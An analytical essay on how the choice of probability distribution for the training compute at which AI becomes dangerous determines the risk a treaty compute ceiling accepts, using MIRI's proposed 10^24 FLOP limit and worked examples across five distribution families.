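# Choosing a probability distribution for the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and what the choice does to a compute ceiling

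## What has to be estimated, and how a ceiling accepts a risk

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several draft international agreements contain such a limit, which is meant to prevent a catastrophe that sufficiently capable AI systems could cause. The most capable systems have so far come from very large training runs, so the agreements would prohibit runs above a set size. Where the ceiling should be set depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system. Nobody has measured that, and nobody could measure it safely. Anyone who sets a ceiling therefore accepts some risk that a dangerous system could be trained below it, whether or not they state how large they think the risk is.

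### Counting computation

Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numeric values that determine its behaviour. This takes mostly additions and multiplications, which are customarily counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total FLOP over the whole run. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) convert speed into total operations for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip. At 312 trillion operations per second, one chip running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a thousand chips perform 1.9 × 10^23.

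Totals this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. 10^26 FLOP is two OOM more than 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the cost of a training run also rises tenfold with an extra OOM, from about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP to about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would in principle prefer a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities and leaves compute alone. Their difficulty is that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do until it exists, and by then the ban may have come too late. A developer can, by contrast, work out training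 compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the chips. Outsiders can check the figure against the use of the chips without reading the developer's code.

The drafters give up accuracy. Heim and Koessler say that more compute correlates with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy and recommend thresholds only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. They add that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban is the strictest requirement, yet MIRI's ban starts an order of magnitude below the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions can be partly reconciled by how easily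 each kind of mistake can be corrected. A regulator whose filter is too loose can lower the threshold the next year, but if a treaty permits a run that produces a catastrophe, it may be too late to correct the threshold.

### The unknown quantity

The quantity to be estimated is *danger-onset compute*, the least training compute needed to produce a system with a specified dangerous capability using the algorithms available on a specified date.

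The definition gives a single number only if it names a capability. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but they also want to halt development before any system can automate AI research. Each capability has its own onset. If every superintelligence could also automate AI research, the onset for automated research is no higher than the onset for superintelligence, so any given ceiling is at least as likely to have passed the first as the second. An analyst who estimates one onset and reports it as the other misstates the risk, whichever distribution they choose.

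The date matters because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year, so a year's delay lowers the onset by about 0.5 to 1.8 OOM.

The estimate also depends on which operations count as training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only the first stage because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, though they also report that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Scher and colleagues count both stages. The training total excludes the computation a finished model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that growth in this computation could undermine rules based on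 training thresholds, so an estimate of danger-onset compute has to include an assumption about how much of it users can afford.

Once all this is settled, danger-onset compute has one true value. A probability distribution over it describes someone's knowledge, not randomness in the value itself. Similarly, two people looking at a sealed jar of coins can bet on different ranges even though the number of coins is fixed. The jar can be opened and the coins counted, but to find the onset directly, someone would have to train larger and larger models until a dangerous one appeared.

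### From a distribution to a risk

Suppose an analyst has spread her belief over the possible values as follows. The figures are invented and come from no source.

| Danger-onset compute (FLOP) | Probability in this band | Probability at or below its upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| below 10^24 | 1% | 1% |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 3% | 4% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 6% | 10% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 15% | 25% |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 25% | 50% |
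| above 10^28 | 50% | 100% |

The middle column shows how much probability falls in each order of magnitude, which is a coarse version of the *density*. The right-hand column is the *cumulative distribution*, usually written F, where F(C) is the probability that the onset lies at or below an amount of compute C. F never falls as C grows, because a larger C includes everything that a smaller one did. A *quantile* is the compute at which F reaches a given probability, so this analyst's 10th percentile is 10^26 FLOP and her median, the 50th percentile, is 10^28 FLOP.

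Now let a treaty set a ceiling at C. It permits every run up to C and forbids every run above. If D stands for danger-onset compute, some permitted run can produce the dangerous system exactly when D is no larger than C. The probability of that is already in the table:

risk accepted at ceiling C = P(D ≤ C) = F(C)

With the invented figures, setting the ceiling at 10^24 means accepting a 1% risk, and setting it at 10^25 means accepting a 4% risk. The calculation also works in reverse, so someone willing to accept a 1% risk would set the ceiling at the 1st percentile of the distribution.

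F(C) is the probability that a training run within the ceiling could produce dangerous AI. For a catastrophe to happen, a developer would also have to make such a run, with methods good enough to get the most out of it, and the resulting system would have to do harm. F(C) is therefore an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from legal runs that use algorithms of the stated date. The formula doesn't account for covert runs above the ceiling or for improvements in algorithms after that date, whatever the choice of C.

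Half of the analyst's probability lies above 10^28, but how she distributes that half makes no difference to a ceiling of 10^24. Only the first row matters for that ceiling, and it is probably the row she knows least about. People can give a rough median, and perhaps a value they would be fairly surprised to find was too high, which is about the 10th percentile. Below that is the *lower tail*, where few could say whether they would put the probability at 1% or 0.1%.

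### MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

The idea of capping compute by treaty predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21, with a review at least once a year because dangerous systems would need less compute over time.

MIRI's version, from November 2025, is the clearest detailed proposal. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must declare the run and get approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. The proposal separately prohibits post-training existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers had already exceeded the training ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50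 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the purpose of the ceiling is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. MIRI concedes that setting the ceiling too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table", but setting it too high would be very dangerous, and nobody knows how high is too high.

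According to MIRI, nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or any other comparably dangerous capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's measured errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows, but MIRI gives two reasons why they don't settle how much is needed. First, an error rate has no practical meaning until someone ties it to a real capability, which is notoriously hard. Second, the laws hold for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both were improving fast.

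MIRI admits to two gambles here. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with whatever people discover by breaking the treaty's ban on algorithm research. They would have to stay under 10^22 because inspectors would notice unapproved methods in the monitored runs. The risk in the first gamble is F(10^24) for the algorithms that exist at the time of the agreement, and the risk in the second is F(10^22) for algorithms that nobody has seen yet. The second risk is larger if illicit research cuts the compute requirement by more than a factor of 100.

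MIRI did not think the models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development.

The last main reason is the argument for caution. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. This seems right to me as a reply to anyone who treats ignorance as permission, but it doesn't determine how low the ceiling should be. A driver who followed it to the letter would stop the car, and a treaty that did so would ban all training. Ignorance is a reason to reject ceilings of 10^23 and 10^22 as well. MIRI must have chosen not to go lower because of the value a lower ceiling would give up,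 and because it believes the danger below 10^24 is small enough to accept.

Among the secondary considerations, timing favours a lower ceiling, because MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when a run of 10^24 FLOP would yield a more capable model than in 2025. Ease of monitoring favours a higher one, because 100,000 chips are harder to hide than 1,000. MIRI gave ease of monitoring little weight, though it did check the ceiling against the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. That cluster, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which MIRI considers far enough beyond what hobbyists do that none would exceed that threshold by accident.

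Nothing in the 2026 record changes these figures. MIRI's May *Summary* repeats them. Scher and colleagues published a conference version of the agreement on 15 July, with the same thresholds and the same argument from uncertainty. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an August fellowship project that does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views, also starts from these thresholds. None of the posts that MIRI's governance team had listed by September announces new thresholds. The draft treaty allows its technical body to change them. If delay would be a security risk, the body can make a change immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the approval of an Executive Council on which the United States and China each hold a veto.

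### The missing probability

MIRI gives no probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous AI, and no distribution from which to calculate one. Its reasons are compatible with a risk of one in a thousand or one in twenty. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of eight proposals, finds four that set a strict ceiling on training compute, at values from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Without the distributions behind these ceilings, a reader cannot tell whether the drafters disagree about how much compute is dangerous or about how much risk to accept.

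In the discussion under MIRI's post, one reader thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low. Any probability given to that view counts in full toward F(10^24), because F never falls as compute rises.

To work out what risk MIRI's ceiling accepts, a reader would first have to choose a capability, because MIRI describes the gamble in terms of superintelligence, but the treaty also aims to prevent automated AI research. The reader would also have to choose which date's algorithms to assume, presumably those available when the treaty enters into force rather than those of November 2025. The reader could then estimate F(10^24) for that capability and date.

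Whether the answer is acceptable depends on a tolerance, which the agreement only hints at. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and observe that societies routinely guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. Taken as a standard, this suggests a tolerance below 0.1%. That figure applies to extinction, while F(C) is only an upper bound on the harm from legal runs, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a tolerance anywhere near 0.1% puts the relevant quantile far below the 10th percentile, where an analyst has no direct judgments to use and the number comes from the formula she chose for the curve.

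## What each family assumes about low compute

An analyst who has estimated a median and a 10th percentile still needs the rest of the curve. Most people get it by picking a *distribution family*, a formula that determines the whole curve once they choose two or three parameters. The formulas are simplest on the scale x = log10(FLOP), where 10^24 FLOP is x = 24 and each OOM adds 1 to x. F(x) is the risk accepted at a ceiling of 10^x FLOP.

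| Family | F(x) | Parameters | What happens to F as x falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | (x − a)/(b − a) from a to b; 0 below a, 1 above b | floor a, top b | loses the same number of percentage points per OOM and reaches zero at a |
| Lognormal | Φ((x − μ)/σ) | median μ, standard deviation σ | shrinks by a larger factor with each OOM |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)) | median m, scale s | shrinks by a constant factor, e^(1/s), with each OOM |
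| Log-t | T_ν((x − m)/s) | median m, scale s, degrees of freedom ν | shrinks roughly as 1/(m − x)^ν, so by a smaller factor with each OOM |
| Pareto | 1 − 10^(−α(x − a)) above a; 0 below a | floor a, exponent α | reaches zero at a, almost in a straight line |

Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, and T_ν is that of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Any spreadsheet can compute both. The prefix "log" means that the named curve applies to x, so a lognormal is an ordinary bell curve over orders of magnitude. All five families can pass through the same median and 10th percentile, but they differ below that percentile because each assumes a different reason why the onset is uncertain. All parameter values in the illustrations here are invented.

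### Equal shares between two bounds

Suppose an analyst knows only that the onset lies between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP. If she spread her probability evenly over FLOP, nine tenths of it would fall in the top order of magnitude (OOM), and the chance of an onset below 10^24 would be about one in ten billion billion. Someone who doesn't know the scale of a quantity can't be that confident. Her beliefs also shouldn't depend on whether she counts in single operations or in trillions, and the only distribution that meets this condition gives every OOM the same probability. Without bounds, those probabilities would add up to infinity, so she has to set a lower and an upper bound. The result is the log-uniform distribution, which here gives each OOM 5%.

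The quantile of a log-uniform at probability p is a + p(b − a), where a and b are the lower and upper bounds on x. With bounds of 23 and 43, a 1% tolerance puts the ceiling at x = 23.2. Raising the upper bound to 60 moves the ceiling only to 23.37, while raising the lower bound to 24 moves it to 24.19. The ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the lower bound, so an analyst who uses a log-uniform because she doesn't know where the threshold lies between the bounds has still in effect set a treaty's ceiling by assuming that 10^23 FLOP is not enough.

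### The dispute over equal shares

Much of the argument over equal shares took place in debate about Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used quantities from biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. One was the computation that evolution performed in producing human brains, about 10^43 operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that human researchers use computation so differently from evolution that the figure is irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that humans can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He thought it reasonable to reject 10^43 as a median, but still found it informative as a rough upper bound.

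In the comments under the post, readers argued about what such a bound implies for much smaller amounts of compute. One commenter held that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough for some task and 10^23 would not, there is a prima facie reason to put 50% on 10^33 being enough. Another found this wild, since computer scientists know the minimum compute that many simple tasks need and how it compares with what the naive method uses. The first commenter replied that the claim was only prima facie because extra evidence often improves a bet. They added that learning that a slow algorithm exists is often a strong sign that a problem is solvable, and that reductions such as 10^40 to 10^30 seem routine for traditional problems like those on graphs, though they had much less data on machine learning.

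The same commenter also said the rule works less well when the bounds are extremely far apart. If they were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), equal shares per OOM would put the median near 2^(2^99), but the commenter would sooner guess 2^(2^50). In that case, it seems better to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. So ignorance alone isn't enough to determine the scale. The case for using orders of magnitude also depends on a feeling that twenty of them is a normal amount to be unsure about.

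The opponent's main objection was that equal shares imply a 20% chance that four more OOM would be enough, though brute-force evolution could achieve almost nothing with so little compute. The opponent conceded that larger neural networks might well succeed at that point, but argued that the compute evolution used sets no bound on what neural networks need. The defender accepted 20% for someone who had only this consideration, but doubted that anyone would ever be in that position.

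A similar exchange followed Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build, because evolution makes things complicated even where simple designs work almost as well. A reader objected to spreading probability evenly from current compute up to the compute evolution used. The reader argued that all the probability for brute-force evolution belongs in a bell curve around the compute where one would expect it to work, and that any probability elsewhere has to come from competing methods. In the reader's view, the chance that a ground-up evolutionary search with only 10 to 100 agents would work is far closer to zero than to 4%. The defender of the even spread agreed about evolution, but said the spread was a first pass at the total over all methods. The defender thought a separate bell curve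 for each method would be better, but that people could trust the resulting total only if they trusted the list of methods to be complete.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post gave an example close to a compute treaty. Suppose every nation bans AI experiments larger than ten times the biggest so far, and someone then proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. The ban still holds, but people should worry more, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may be too, perhaps after a decade of research. The opponent replied that the example works because the gap is small. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times more efficient, but a gain of 10^10 nearly always means a different class of algorithm, and the old figure is then of little use. The opponent also asked what in the argument would change if Cotra's report had put evolution at 10^60.

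Forecasters had the same disagreement over a thought experiment in which developers suddenly get twelve more OOM of compute. Its proponent thought the developers would very probably succeed. Someone who puts 80% on success within twelve OOM but only 20% on success within six must put 60% on the seventh to the twelfth. The proponent called that overconfident, because nobody knows enough to think the eleventh OOM is so much more likely than the thirteenth. A critic replied with an example involving two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads. If it is tails, the player scores 2 if the second coin is heads and 3 if it is tails, so the chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If we then learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Rescaling the other two chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% and 50%, because the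 second coin carries no information about the first.

The critic argued that evidence for methods that need a lot of compute can leave the probability of low-compute methods unchanged. An argument that brute force works with twelve more orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute may move probability from "more than twelve" to "seven to twelve" and barely change the probability of "fewer than four". The critic still expected the low range to gain some probability, though less than its proportional share. The proponent thought the argument was also evidence about low compute, since it would have been nearly as convincing with ten OOM as with twelve.

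The critic seems right that someone has to argue for the link. A proof that 10^36 FLOP is enough should raise F(24) only so far as it bears on methods that could work at 10^24. But the two sides can share one formula, a *mixture*, in which each method i gets a weight w_i and a curve F_i of its own:

F(x) = w_1 F_1(x) + w_2 F_2(x) + … + w_u U(x)

Each weight is the probability that a method needs the least compute of all those that work, and U covers methods nobody has listed. Suppose the listed methods have bell curves centred on 10^28, 10^33 and 10^43 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, and weights of 50%, 30% and 15%. The remaining 5% goes to unlisted methods, spread evenly per OOM from 10^20 to 10^43 FLOP. F(24) is then 1.1%, more than four fifths of it from the unlisted methods. Clustering describes well the methods people can name, but those methods may hardly matter for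 a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

### Bell curves from many factors

The usual justification for a bell curve considers a single method and treats the compute it needs as a product of factors. Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky's list of the quantities that Cotra's model treats as known: how much computation the system uses per second, how many parameters that requires, and how many examples it takes to train them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each, as long as none dominates. So x, the logarithm of compute, is approximately normal, and compute is approximately lognormal.

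A normal curve falls very fast away from the middle. With a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, F is 2.3% at three OOM below the median, 0.38% at four, 0.04% at five and 0.003% at six. These steps divide the risk by about 6, 9 and 14. An analyst who uses this family therefore assumes that each OOM further below the median divides the risk by more than the previous one did.

That claim needs many factors, because with only a few the theorem describes the middle of the curve well but not the far tail. If four independent factors are each equally likely to lie anywhere within 1.5 OOM of their central values, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.7 OOM. The true probability of a sum at least five OOM below the median is 0.05%, while the matching normal curve gives 0.2%, so here the lognormal overstates the risk. It understates the risk when one factor has a small chance of being tiny. For example,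 if there is a 2% chance that a known but neglected technique cuts the requirement by five OOM, on top of the ordinary bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, the chance of an onset at least five OOM below the old median is 1.0%. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.15%.

Correlation between factors adds more probability at low compute. Nine independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, have a combined standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, which puts 2.3% of the probability at least three OOM below the median. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is nearly 2.8 OOM, and the figure rises to 14%. Such correlation is plausible. Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's parameter estimates may not describe properties of the first successful design. If a different design succeeds first, the estimates are all wrong for the same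 reason.

The product argument also describes each method separately, while the onset depends on whichever method needs the least compute. Cotra's report, in a passage quoted by Karnofsky, makes the same point about dates. By the time one route is affordable, somebody may have taken that route or any cheaper one, so estimates for a single route should be too low. Cotra weighed this against other distortions and treated her result as a rough central estimate. The effect can be large at low compute. If five independent routes each have a 0.4% chance of working at or below some ceiling, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

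### Bell curves of unknown width

An analyst who chooses a bell curve must also choose its width, and she has no good way to know it, so she should average over several widths. If she gives equal weight to standard deviations of 1 and 2 OOM, the narrow curve puts practically no probability six OOM or more below the median and the wide one puts 0.13% there, for an average of 0.07%. A single bell curve with the same standard deviation as this mixture puts less than 0.01% there. Far from the median, nearly all the probability comes from the widest curve to which she gives any real weight.

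The log-t averages bell curves over a continuous range of widths. If the variance follows an inverse gamma distribution, the average is exactly a Student t curve. The degrees of freedom, ν, measure how well the forecaster knows the width. For example, a statistician who estimates an unknown mean and variance from four independent observations would predict the fifth with a t curve of 3 degrees of freedom. As ν grows, the curve approaches the normal.

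With ν = 3, F is 2.9% at three scale units below the median, 0.46% at six and 0.06% at twelve. Far below the median, doubling the distance divides the risk by about eight. Under a normal distribution, the risk at twelve standard deviations below the median is effectively zero.

The log-t's weak point is that ν is hard to justify. Nobody has even one observation of danger-onset compute, let alone the four that ν = 3 would imply. An analyst might base the width on how far forecasts of other technologies have missed, but there is no obvious way to get ν = 3 from those misses. The curve also gives some probability to impossibly low compute. With a median of 10^28 FLOP and a scale of 2 OOM, it puts 0.04% on an onset below a single operation. That is harmless against a tolerance of 1%, but it would use up two fifths of a tolerance of 0.1%. The analyst can cut the curve off at some floor, but she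 then has to justify the floor.

### Repeated trials

The Pareto distribution comes from treating progress as a series of attempts. Davidson (2021) developed the fullest version in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost. He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year since AI research began in 1956 as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assuming that every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset. After N failures, the chance of success at the next trial is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this gives 1/66 for the following year and 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

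Davidson rejects that 20%, because Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year. He replaces the even spread over success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and sets it with two numbers. One is the *first-trial probability*. The other is the number of *virtual successes*, which governs how quickly failures lower the estimate. The number of trials up to the first success then has a *beta-geometric* distribution. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, it reduces to a short formula:

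P(success within n trials) = n/(n + X − 1)

Half the probability falls within about the first X trials. If X is 300, the chance of success in the sixteen years after 64 failures is 16/379, or 4%, which is the figure Davidson reports for these inputs.

Applying this to compute requires defining how much compute counts as one trial. Davidson uses percentage increases in the compute behind the largest systems, such as a doubling (one OOM is 3.32 doublings). He prefers them to fixed amounts because only they express deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort required. The choice between percentage increases and fixed amounts determines which family of distributions results.

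If the chance of success per doubling were known and constant, the compute at onset would follow an exact Pareto distribution. With a 5% chance per doubling, the probability that the onset is still ahead falls by 16% for every OOM above the floor. If the chance is unknown, the distribution is a blend of Paretos, and this probability falls as a power of the number of *doublings*, which is far slower than a power of FLOP. If the first doubling has a 5% chance of success in both cases, and the unknown case starts with one virtual success, the probability remaining fifty doublings above the floor is 8% with a known rate and 28% with an unknown one. Both cases give 5% at the first doubling, so uncertainty about the success rate thickens the upper tail without changing the bottom of the curve.

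If a trial is instead a fixed amount of compute, the number of trials n is proportional to compute C, and the short formula becomes F = C/(C + C_m), where C_m is the median. This is a log-logistic, a different family, in which the odds of having reached the onset, F/(1 − F), are proportional to compute. A commenter in a forum discussion of AI timelines reached much the same rule by assuming that risk is proportional to available compute and using odds to keep it below 100%. Under this rule, a 10% risk becomes 53% after one more OOM of compute and 92% after two, so the commenter said that once the risk is sizeable, near-certainty is only a few years away. Each OOM less compute divides a small risk by ten. Another participant objected that nobody knows the growth rate that well and that one should average over many possible rates. A log-logistic with a larger scale s has a gentler slope, but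 it still assumes a single slope.

The analyst's choice of trial therefore determines what she assumes about low compute. If each trial is a fixed amount of compute, every level down to the first trial gets some probability. If each trial is a doubling, the first doubling has to start somewhere, and levels below that point get no probability. Davidson calls this point the start of the regime and chooses it so that we learn very little from earlier failures about the chances after it. In his central case for compute, he gives equal weight to starting in 1956 and to starting when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable. A forecaster can reasonably make that kind of judgment, but someone using it to set a ceiling would be assuming that every level below the starting point is safe.

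Davidson argues that a different framework would not change his results significantly, because they depend on his inputs more than on the form of the distribution. That is believable for the question he was answering, the chance of AGI by 2036, where his central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He found that the first-trial probability was the most important input and the hardest to pin down, and that once he had fixed it, the start of the regime mattered little. For a compute ceiling, the start of the regime, or floor, matters more. Setting the ceiling one doubling above the floor means accepting a risk equal to the first-trial probability. If that probability is 5%, a 1% risk tolerance is reached before the first doubling is complete, so the ceiling ends up very close to wherever the analyst put the floor.

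One of Davidson's extensions shows that the form of the distribution affects the probabilities at the low end. He considers models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials. These models give probabilities for 2036 similar to those of a single-achievement model, but a lower chance of success in the first decades. The same thing happens with compute. If a single-achievement model gives a 5% chance at the first doubling, requiring two independent achievements instead, with their success rates adjusted to keep the same overall median, lowers that chance to 1.3%.

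### What "heavy-tailed" does and doesn't mean

An analyst who chooses a heavy-tailed distribution to allow for surprises has not necessarily allowed for the one that should worry someone setting a ceiling, which is AI becoming dangerous at very low compute. The term means only that very large values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential curve. Measured in FLOP, the lognormal, the log-logistic, the log-t and the Pareto all qualify.

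The Pareto shows most clearly that a heavy upper tail doesn't guarantee a lower ceiling. With a floor of 10^25 FLOP and an exponent of 0.1, it has a median of 10^28 FLOP and puts 3% of its probability above 10^40 FLOP. A lognormal with the same median and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude puts less than one part in a thousand trillion there. Yet at a 1% tolerance, the Pareto permits a ceiling of just over 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the lognormal's ceiling of about 10^24.5 FLOP. Even a tolerance of one in a million would permit 10^25 FLOP under the Pareto, because it puts no probability below its floor.

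Davidson gives a 10% to 20% probability that AGI will never arrive. Even that hardly affects a ceiling, because moving 10% of the probability evenly from across the curve to "no amount of compute is enough" only lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%.

The lower tail of danger-onset compute D is the upper tail of 1/D, so the analyst can check whether 1/D is heavy-tailed on the scale of orders of magnitude (OOMs). If D is Pareto, 1/D has a hard maximum. If D is lognormal, 1/D is also lognormal, and its tail is thin on this scale. If D is log-t, 1/D is also log-t, with heavy tails at both ends. The log-t is the only one of the five families in which lowering the compute ceiling by each further OOM removes an ever smaller fraction of the remaining risk.

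That symmetry is an assumption too. The onset might be surprisingly low because someone finds an algorithm that needs much less compute, or surprisingly high because present methods stop improving, as Yudkowsky expected of the GPT architecture. These are separate questions, and an analyst could be sure about one but not the other. In a symmetric family, an analyst who widens the curve because she doubts that scaling will continue also raises the risk at 10^24 FLOP, even if her view of algorithmic progress hasn't changed. Cotra used skewed lognormals instead.

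## Fitting the families to the same judgments

A hypothetical analyst puts the 10th percentile of danger-onset compute at 10^26 FLOP, the median at 10^30 and the 90th percentile at 10^34. These figures are illustrative and come from no source, but they stay fixed from here on. On the scale x = log10(FLOP) they are 26, 30 and 34, so the outer two are each four orders of magnitude from the median. Any family that is symmetric on this scale and has an adjustable centre and width can therefore match all three judgments.

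### Solving for the parameters

A log-uniform distribution spreads probability evenly across OOM, so the 80% she put between x = 26 and x = 34 gives each of those eight OOM 10%. The 10% left on each side covers one more OOM, so the distribution runs from 10^25 to 10^35.

The 10th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.282 standard deviations below the median. For the lognormal, this distance must equal 4 OOM, so the standard deviation is 4/1.282 = 3.12 OOM. For the log-logistic, the odds at the 10th percentile are 9 to 1 against the onset lying that low, so e^(4/s) = 9 and the scale s is 4/ln 9 = 1.82 OOM. The 10th percentile of a Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom lies 1.638 scale units below the median, so the log-t's scale is 4/1.638 = 2.44 OOM.

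A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is six orders of magnitude below her median. Under the lognormal, that is 6/3.12 = 1.92 standard deviations, so the risk that the danger threshold lies below the ceiling is 2.7%. Under the log-logistic, the ceiling is 1.5 times as far below the median as the 10th percentile is, so the odds against are 9^1.5 = 27 to 1 and the risk is 1/28, or 3.6%. Under the log-t, the ceiling is 2.46 scale units below the median and the risk is 4.6%. Under the log-uniform, the risk is zero because 10^24 is below the distribution's minimum.

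She sets the ceiling for a 1% risk at the 1st percentile of each distribution. For the normal curve, that is 2.326 standard deviations, or 7.3 OOM, below the median. It is 8.4 OOM below the median for the log-logistic and 11.1 OOM below for the log-t.

| Family | Fitted parameters | Risk accepted at 10^24 | Risk accepted at 10^25 | Ceiling for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | floor 10^25, top 10^35 | 0 | 0 | 10^25.1 |
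| Lognormal | median 10^30, standard deviation 3.12 OOM | 2.7% | 5.5% | 10^22.7 |
| Log-logistic | median 10^30, scale 1.82 OOM | 3.6% | 6.0% | 10^21.6 |
| Log-t, 3 degrees of freedom | median 10^30, scale 2.44 OOM | 4.6% | 6.7% | 10^18.9 |

A thousand A100s running at full speed would reach the log-uniform's ceiling in about fifteen months, the lognormal's in two days, the log-logistic's in under four hours, and the log-t's in 26 seconds. If the analyst tolerates a 1% risk, MIRI's 10^24 is stricter than she needs under the log-uniform and too loose by 1.3 to 5.1 OOM under the other three.

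### Why the ceilings lie so far apart

The four curves give risks at 10^24 that differ by less than five percentage points, but the ceilings they give for a fixed risk differ by more than six orders of magnitude. Each row of the table below shows the risks at a fixed ceiling, and reading down a column gives the ceiling for a fixed risk.

| Compute (FLOP) | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Log-t |
|---|---|---|---|
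| 10^26 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| 10^24 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 10^23 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 10^22 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 10^21 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 10^20 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 10^19 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

At 10^24 the lognormal is 1.7 points above 1%, and it falls 1.5 points over the next OOM down. The log-t is 3.6 points above 1% at 10^24, and it falls less with each OOM. Between 10^20 and 10^19 it falls only 0.3 of a point. Where a curve is this flat, a small difference in risk corresponds to a large difference in compute.

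The gap between the ceilings depends heavily on how small a risk the analyst will accept. For a 5% risk, the four ceilings range from 10^25.5 down to 10^24.3, little more than one order of magnitude. For a 0.1% risk, they are 10^25.0, 10^20.4, 10^17.4 and 10^5.1. The lowest is about a hundred thousand operations, which one A100 performs in less than a billionth of a second. Nobody believes a run that small could produce a dangerous AI, and the analyst never suggested it. Her three judgments were about runs at least a hundred times larger than MIRI's ceiling, and the 10^5.1 figure comes from the shape of the t curve's lower tail.

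All the families give a 10% risk at 10^26 because the analyst fitted each one to that figure. Their agreement at that point confirms only that the fitting worked and is no evidence that the figure is robust.

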